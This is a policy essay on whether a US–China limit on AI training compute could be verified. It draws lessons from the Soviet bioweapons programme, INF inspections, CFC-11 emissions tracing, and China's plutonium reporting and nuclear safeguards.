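One useful test would put a few hundred older chips in a third country. One team would try to hide training runs from the monitoring instruments, while another would try to extract commercial secrets from the readings. Both governments would then know how often the instruments detected the hidden runs and how much commercial information the readings revealed.

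It isn't clear who would organise this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements had not identified who would staff the new channel for warning of AI incidents. Asia Society notes that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, and that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the stronger Chinese testing bodies, is on the US Entity List.

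Each government would probably keep its best evasion methods out of the test, so the detection rate would apply only to the methods the governments were willing to share.

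## What earlier agreements show about strong states and foreign checks

Past agreements can supply some evidence that a joint test could not, because the governments involved had real reasons to cheat and could use their best methods to do so. Of the five cases below, three involve China and two involve the Soviet Union, which controlled its weapons industry at least as tightly as China controls its data centres.

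### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and central control helped the state hide the breach. The army ran some of the laboratories. Others belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose work on vaccines and medicines provided cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, whom the security services watched closely, deciding who could travel abroad.

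Satellite photographs led American analysts to suspect several sites, but a building that produces anthrax for weapons can look much like one that produces vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Rumours reached an émigré magazine in West Germany, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors repeated that account in the United States in 1988 and persuaded some American scientists.

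Good physical evidence existed all along. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound on the same day, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. But the outbreak stayed inside the country, and the KGB took the hospital records. Foreign scientists couldn't map the cases until they gained access to the city in 1992. Two local pathologists who had hidden tissue samples and notes helped them.

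The first detailed account of the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force. Proposals for checking a compute limit also count on insiders, and this case is discouraging because a secret training project would need far fewer people than Biopreparat had, leaving fewer who could report it.

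In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak and that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Western experts never entered the main military laboratories. Daley notes that negotiations to give the convention its own inspection system also failed, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

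### American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, including 1,846 Soviet missiles. The Soviet state owned the factories and its army held the missiles, so Moscow could carry out the treaty.

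Soviet compliance with the ban on SS-20 missiles was hard to verify. Satellites could photograph missile bases but could not count spare missiles stored indoors. The SS-20's first stage also closely resembled that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union was still allowed to make.

Soviet leaders had resisted inspectors for decades, and in 1963 they offered only three visits a year to check a nuclear test ban. Under Mikhail Gorbachev they accepted up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. They also let up to 30 Americans live beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and monitor its gates day and night. The Americans could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside a few missile canisters each year. Soviet monitors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah on similar terms.

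The arrangement sometimes broke down. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the two governments had to settle how the X-ray machine would be used. The United States had proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere, but once Moscow seemed willing to agree, American intelligence agencies and weapons companies objected to Soviet visits. US negotiators then narrowed their proposal to listed sites.

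The known problems arose outside those sites. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty was signed and had never listed. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. If the accusation was right, American intelligence found a state-sanctioned breach after inspections had ended. Inspections might not have caught it even if they had continued, since they covered only listed sites.

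### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010. China announced that it had stopped in 2007. Beijing could close the registered chemical plants, but it had much less control over thousands of small foam companies and the workshops that could make the gas for them cheaply.

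Foreigners could detect the emissions without access to any of these places, because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that its concentration had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Their evidence suggested a source in eastern Asia, but they could not name a country.

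*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed the search with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate where the air had come from and concluded that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012.

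The extra gas came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Officials in these two provinces had also under-reported air pollution. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts the region's share of the global increase at about 40 to 60%. The monitoring network has gaps, according to The Conversation (2019), so some of the rest may have come from places with no station nearby.

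Air samples could identify a region, but not a factory or the officials who had known. Investigators on the ground supplied some of the missing detail. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed some illegal plants, so the breach was probably unauthorised, although some local officials may have tolerated it.

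By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, give or take 1,000, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). This was close to the 2008–2012 level and about 10,000 tonnes a year below the 2014–2017 level. Beijing's contribution to the fall is hard to determine, because emissions of two related chemicals had started to drop a year or two earlier, so production may have begun to decline before the 2018 inspections.

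Even so, this is fairly good evidence that the Chinese state can stop an unauthorised breach once somebody has found it. It is weaker evidence that China would find a breach first, because the increase began around 2013 and the public learned about it five years later from foreign scientists.

### The plutonium reports that stopped

Plutonium separated from used reactor fuel can go into new fuel or into weapons. In 1997 nine countries, including China, adopted guidelines under which each reports its civilian plutonium holdings to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) every year. The guidelines are voluntary, and the agency does not check every figure. Of the roughly 379 tonnes that countries declared for the end of 2024, about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to verify where nuclear material is.

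China last reported its civilian plutonium holdings to the IAEA on 18 September 2017, in figures covering 2016, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). China declared 40.9 kilograms and, as of 2 March 2026, had not reported for any year from 2017 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The panel's later survey, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), also gives 2016 as the last year covered.

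The Chinese state controls its nuclear industry tightly and could surely have produced a one-page report. The United States missed its report for 2023 but filed one for 2024, so a single gap may be only a delay, but China's eight missing years look deliberate. China's 2017 letter called the reporting a commitment, so failing to report broke at least a political promise, though not a treaty.

The missing reports do not show that China has used civilian plutonium in weapons. The last declared stock was small, about five times the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Outsiders worry about how much China could produce later. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, estimates that civilian plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if China ignored the political risks.

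China's new fast reactors can produce plutonium suitable for weapons, but they use Russian fuel and technology, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that the supply terms rule out military use of the material they produce. Governments outside the arrangement have no obvious way to check that China follows those terms. They could easily see that China had stopped issuing its plutonium reports, but China seems to have faced few consequences for stopping.

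### The nuclear sites China chose to offer

China admits international inspectors to some of its nuclear sites. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that China surprised other delegates in 1985 by offering to put some civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. The resulting agreement took effect in September 1989.

Countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept any, and China's terms, set out in IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), are much looser:

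- China lists the civilian sites it is willing to open, and can add or remove sites as it sees fit.
- The IAEA chooses which of the listed sites to inspect.
- China can withdraw material from an inspected site by notifying the agency, which ends safeguards on that material.
- China must approve the inspectors, and the agency needs its consent to publish even a summary of the material under safeguards.

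By April 2026 China had offered 30 sites, according to *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry mentions several kinds of reactor, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. It does not mention a fast reactor or a plant that separates plutonium, the facilities most relevant to the missing reports.

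The IAEA inspects very few of the sites China offers for inspection. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020), a restricted document that later appeared on a law blog, reports that the agency selected three of the 26 available sites that year and carried out eight inspections at two of them. By 2024 the sites under safeguards were one power reactor and one enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual review of nuclear policy (2026). China has also signed an additional protocol, but unlike those in many other countries, it does not let inspectors visit further locations at short notice.

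The low numbers are partly the IAEA's choice, because it has limited money and more reason to watch countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States offered 273 sites in 2019, and the agency selected one. Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons and had about as many nuclear sites as China listed, received 59 inspections. China probably controls its nuclear industry at least as tightly as Brazil does, so the difference came from what each country had agreed to.

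No breach of the Chinese agreement is known, but the agreement would be hard to break. For 2019, the IAEA concluded that material in the selected sites of the five nuclear powers "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn". That conclusion would still be true if a government had properly withdrawn some material and then used it in a bomb.

A compute agreement on these terms would be fairly easy for Beijing to accept. China could take a data centre off the list, use it for a forbidden training run and put it back two months later. Foreign governments would at least know when they had lost access to a data centre, which is more information than they would have about an undeclared one.

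### Control, physical traces and permission

The table compares how foreigners got their evidence in each case.

| Case | Central control | What foreigners could observe | Breach | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Very strong | Satellite images and rumours | State-sanctioned | An accidental leak, a defector and an admission | Some visits, which soon stopped |
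| INF missiles | Very strong | Satellite images, inspections and permanent monitors | Alleged state-sanctioned breach after inspections ended | American intelligence | The United States left the treaty |
| CFC-11 | Strong over registered plants, weak over small factories | Gas reaching stations in Japan and South Korea | Probably unauthorised | Air measurements and investigators | China closed some plants and emissions fell |
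| Civil plutonium reports | Very strong | China's own figures, up to 2016 | State-sanctioned, of a voluntary commitment | The reports stopped arriving | No reports for 2017–2024 |
| Safeguards at Chinese nuclear sites | Very strong | Inspections at a few listed sites | None known | Does not apply | Two sites under safeguards in 2024 |

Central control did not make the Soviet biological programme easier to check than CFC-11 production. Foreigners learned about the CFC-11 production within about five years, although Beijing may not have known who was making it. They took much longer to confirm what the Soviet government had ordered in its biological programme.

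The two Soviet cases show the same thing more directly because they overlapped. From 1988 until the Soviet Union collapsed, American monitors lived in Votkinsk while Biopreparat continued its secret work elsewhere. The same government had strong control over both industries, but it opened the missile factory because Gorbachev wanted the treaty and kept the biological laboratories closed because opening them would have exposed a breach.

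Foreign instruments could detect the CFC-11 because the gas crossed borders, whether or not Beijing wanted it to. At Sverdlovsk, the physical evidence stayed inside the country, so the Soviet government could keep foreigners away from it for 13 years.

A trace is also much less useful when the activity behind it can be lawful. Plants that separate plutonium release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that can drift abroad, where instruments may detect it. Gas from plants in other countries can obscure the source, but even a clear signal could not show whether the plutonium was for a power station or a warhead.

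In the INF and safeguards cases, most of the useful evidence was available because governments chose to allow it. They decided how much access to give and agreed to it only for a limited time. The visits to Russian laboratories stopped, the missile inspections expired and China's plutonium reports ended. Central control helped governments carry out their decisions equally well whether they chose to open a site or keep it closed. When the Soviet government agreed to admit American inspectors, for example, no factory manager could refuse them.

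China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that nuclear powers should increase transparency voluntarily and in light of their own security, which would leave Beijing to decide what it discloses. The ministry also opposes developing verification measures separately from specific treaties, so Beijing may be reluctant to test ways of checking a compute limit before negotiating the limit itself. But the ministry supports scientific research on verification, so the objection may not apply to a small joint experiment.

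China has accepted permanent monitoring instruments when other countries did the same. It agreed to build 11 stations and a laboratory for the worldwide network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, and by April 2026 it had finished all but one station. These instruments detect explosions anywhere and reveal little about what happens inside Chinese laboratories, so they are much easier to accept than meters in a data centre.

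### How much five cases can prove

The Soviet biological programme is enough to show that strong central control does not guarantee verifiability. But five cases are too few to show how often physical traces or political permission will work.

The five cases are not a random sample. They are well documented and were chosen because they differ in useful ways. Even if they were a random sample and all five fitted a rule, the rule could still fail up to about 45% of the time at the usual 95% confidence level. The cases also probably make detection look easier than it is, because they cannot include a state-sanctioned breach that nobody ever discovered.

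The cases differ in motive as well as in sources of evidence. Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington and faced heavy military costs, while the earlier Soviet leaders who expanded the biological programme expected to gain from secrecy. The CFC-11 makers were small businesses trying to save money. A Chinese government that thought AI would decide its rivalry with the United States might behave more like those earlier Soviet leaders, whatever the technology.

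### What is different about compute

Almost any large new source of CFC-11 was suspicious because countries had agreed to stop producing it, and a station in Japan could sample the gas. Computation releases no such gas. Data centres give off heat, but lawful ones do too, and permitted and forbidden training can look the same from outside. Heat would therefore be similar evidence only under a high cap on cluster size.

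Scientists could also use the atmosphere to work out a total for the whole world, including gas from undeclared factories. The nearest equivalent for compute is an estimate of all the chips a country has obtained. For China, that estimate is far too rough to reveal a few thousand missing chips, which could be enough for a dangerous breach if the limit were low.

Violations of compute limits would also leave less time for detection. It took five years to discover the CFC-11 emissions, and the damage was still limited because the ozone layer changes slowly. A large cluster could exceed a low training cap within days. Daley points out that if monitors detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened without having had any warning. By then, closing the data centre would not recover the copies.

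The Votkinsk arrangement may be the most useful precedent, since governments could also place permanent monitors at the factories that make or package AI chips. But the monitors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles about 16 metres long and could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. Monitors at a chip factory would have to account for hundreds of thousands of chips a year, each small enough that a courier could carry several in a backpack. Governments would also have to find the factories first, and the monitors could do nothing about chips already in the country.
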